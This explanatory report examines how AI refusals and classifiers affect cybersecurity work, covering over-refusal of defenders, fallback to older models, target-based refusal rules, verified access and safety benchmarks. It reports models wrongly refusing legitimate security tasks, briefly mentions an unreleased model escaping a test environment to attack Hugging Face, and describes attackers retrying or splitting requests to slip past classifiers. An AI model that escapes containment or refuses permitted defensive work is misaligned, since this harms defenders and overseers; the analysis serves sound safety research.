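According to Cisco Talos, the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. Talos calls the defenders' loss a "safety penalty" because every refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, while the attacker loses nothing. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in the argument, but the case supports it because the intrusion had already happened and blocking the defenders' requests did nothing to stop it.

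The blocks did not prevent the investigation, and Hugging Face does not estimate how much time it lost to them. A smaller organisation without spare hardware or staff who can run a large model might have lost much more. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

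### Passing the request to another model

Anthropic's main remedy for wrongful blocks is *fallback*, in which a request that a classifier declines goes to another model. Bricken and colleagues describe Fable 5's safeguards as "deliberately conservative". At launch, Anthropic offered fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for every topic in biology and cybersecurity. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic said fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct and wrongful blocks.

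A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three from a permitted list. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. For example, if a request is refused because it asks for the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt. Developers have to turn fallback on for every request, including those from subagents, so a refusal can still halt a task if they miss one part of the program.

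Users also need to know when a weaker model has answered. After criticism in June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this fallback visible for requests flagged as work on frontier AI models. Its documentation now says every response names the model that produced it.

Falling back to an older model when classifiers block a request can greatly raise the chance that a harmful request gets an answer. Suppose a strong model and its classifiers let a harmful answer through in 0.01% of attempts, and the classifiers block 90% of attempts. If the older model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the blocked requests, the total chance per attempt rises to about 0.9%, roughly 90 times the chance without fallback.

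The comparison overstates the added danger. The extra answers come from a weaker model, and anyone with access to that model could have asked it directly. Anthropic says it matches its safeguards in each policy area to each model's capability. On that reasoning, a block on Fable protects against Fable's abilities, and the older model can safely answer some requests that Fable shouldn't. This works only if Anthropic has judged the older model's abilities correctly, including what it can do over many steps. The system's overall refusal rate depends heavily on the older model, as it did in the prompt-injection tests described earlier.

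After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the older model for about an hour. This saves honest users from repeated blocks but leaves them with a weaker model for the rest of the task. It should slightly hinder a program that keeps testing Fable's classifiers within one conversation, although the program can leave fallback off or start a new conversation.

### Which security tasks to refuse

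Better rules could reduce wrongful refusals without making harmful answers more likely. Two proposals for security work both start from the problem that models often decide whether to answer a request based on what the user says about it, and anyone can change what they say.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that an agent examine the target before deciding whether to refuse. Under this framework, which sorts targets into three groups, an agent should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always agree to attack obvious practice targets. For all other targets, the decision depends on context.

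Researchers tested eight models on 20 web vulnerabilities, five times each. In one test, the vulnerabilities were on bare practice servers that carried the addresses of real websites. Under the proposed rules, the ideal refusal rate for this test is 0%. In another test, the same vulnerabilities appeared within real websites from the four protected areas, and the ideal rate is 100%.

| Model | Refused, practice servers | Refused, protected websites |
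|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | at most 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every case wrong in both tests. Making it refuse more or less often would have fixed its results on one test at the expense of the other. Jones and colleagues attribute the errors to models judging a target by its address. Across all eight models, the agent examined the target and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs on the protected websites. These are older models, and automated judges scored the runs, but judging errors are unlikely to explain such a complete reversal.

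A rule based on the target should hold up better under retrying than one based on the user's explanation, because rewording a request doesn't change whether the target is a hospital's website or a practice server. Such a rule doesn't help when an attacker splits the task and the agent writing the code never sees the target. An agent that examines the target before refusing may also have already given some help, because examining a system is the first stage of attacking it.

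The list of forbidden targets could also be unfair to hospitals and power companies. They need to test their own systems, but a strict ban would deny their staff help that a shop's security team might get. Jones and colleagues accept that agents can't reliably verify authorisation. Most security work falls into their framework's context-dependent group, which they leave for policymakers, industry and AI developers to refine.

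The AI security company Irregular would ignore the user's stated purpose. In Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, three frontier models refused one request and accepted another that asked for exactly the same actions with a different explanation. Irregular proposes rating each request as low, moderate or high on five points:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
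- how much harm could follow if the user were malicious
- how much expertise the answer would demonstrate
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A provider can then base a policy on the ratings. A very restrictive policy would allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The same request would get the same decision whatever story came with it, so a program that varied only the story would gain nothing. The ratings could also help with cases like Hugging Face's, because summarising an attacker's log contributes little to an attack and helps the defender a great deal, even though the log is full of attack code.

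Experts currently assign the ratings by hand, and a classifier trained to replace them would also make mistakes. The framework rates each request in isolation, which Irregular acknowledges may miss an attacker who splits a task across several requests. If the requester's purpose is never considered, a professional with written permission gets the same refusal as a criminal who sends the same text.

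### Wider access for verified users

Verified access tries to reduce refusals for legitimate users by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, describes these programs as giving approved specialists fewer automatic refusals while still banning plainly malicious work. OpenAI's program covers tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking fixes, but requires a higher level of approval for developing working attacks under controlled conditions.

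Verification can greatly expand what a professional can do with a model. In an internal OpenAI test reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*, the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Most of the gap probably comes from refusals and blocks, though differences in skill may account for some of it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a successor, which followed in November, as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training should limit accidents, but it can't show that the researchers had permission to set that scope.

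Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10,000 people want help with risky security work and 100 of them are attackers. If verification approves 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers, attackers fall from 1% of applicants to about 0.06% of those approved. Verification also unfairly shuts out 1,980 honest people, about 21 for every attacker it stops.

Independent researchers, students and people in small organisations will probably find it hardest to prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. This helps hospitals that can't afford the tools, but not people whose work is hard to document. People also have to enrol before they need help. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's scheme only after the attack, according to *OpenAI Models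 Hack Hugging Face*.

Approved users give up some privacy. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's most capable tier comes with stronger identity checks and account-level oversight. One critic, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers, where higher-risk clients face deeper review and continuing surveillance. Security researchers' requests are also sensitive because they may describe unfixed flaws.

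Someone who stole a verified user's account or access key would gain that user's privileges. In October, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a breach of OpenCode's online console might have exposed customers' keys for all three companies' models. A key with wider permissions is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and an automated pipeline could use it thousands of times before the key's owner noticed. Verified access therefore makes monitoring more important, even though monitoring is one of the things its critics object to.

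Refusing a defender prevents little harm if an attacker can get nearly the same help from an open model. An article in Lawfare argues that open models already speed up offensive work by experts, although they can't yet run fully automated campaigns on request. The case for all these restrictions is strongest where the best commercial models are clearly ahead of open ones, and a provider would have to keep checking where that is.

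### Scoring both kinds of error

A test that counts only harmful answers gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. On 1 December 2026, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index, which also counts wrongful refusals. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as combining two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. The index is a weighted mean of the two, with more weight on refusing harmful requests.

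A model that refused everything would still score 67% on an ordinary weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals. Jones and colleagues instead multiply a model's success rate on practice targets by the share of harmless tasks it doesn't refuse, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. But their score doesn't fall when a model helps with harmful tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74%, largely because it seldom refused anything.

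The Safety Index draws on four public evaluations and a fifth, by Artificial Analysis, that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms, chosen with industry partners, that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids disputes over what a model should refuse but leaves out much of the security work where defenders and attackers need the same help. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would have helped Hugging Face.

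Comparisons between open and commercial models also need care. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. The commercial results can therefore include blocks by the provider, while the open results depend only on the model's own refusals. This setup matches how a determined user would access each model, but it doesn't show which model has better refusal training.

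The index defines its refusal rate per harmful request and sets no attempt budget, so the rate doesn't measure how well refusals hold up in a retry pipeline. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 99.5% of harmless ones looks excellent on both rates. If its errors are independent, an attacker who tries one request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a legitimate agent with a 200-step task has the same chance of being wrongly refused at least once.
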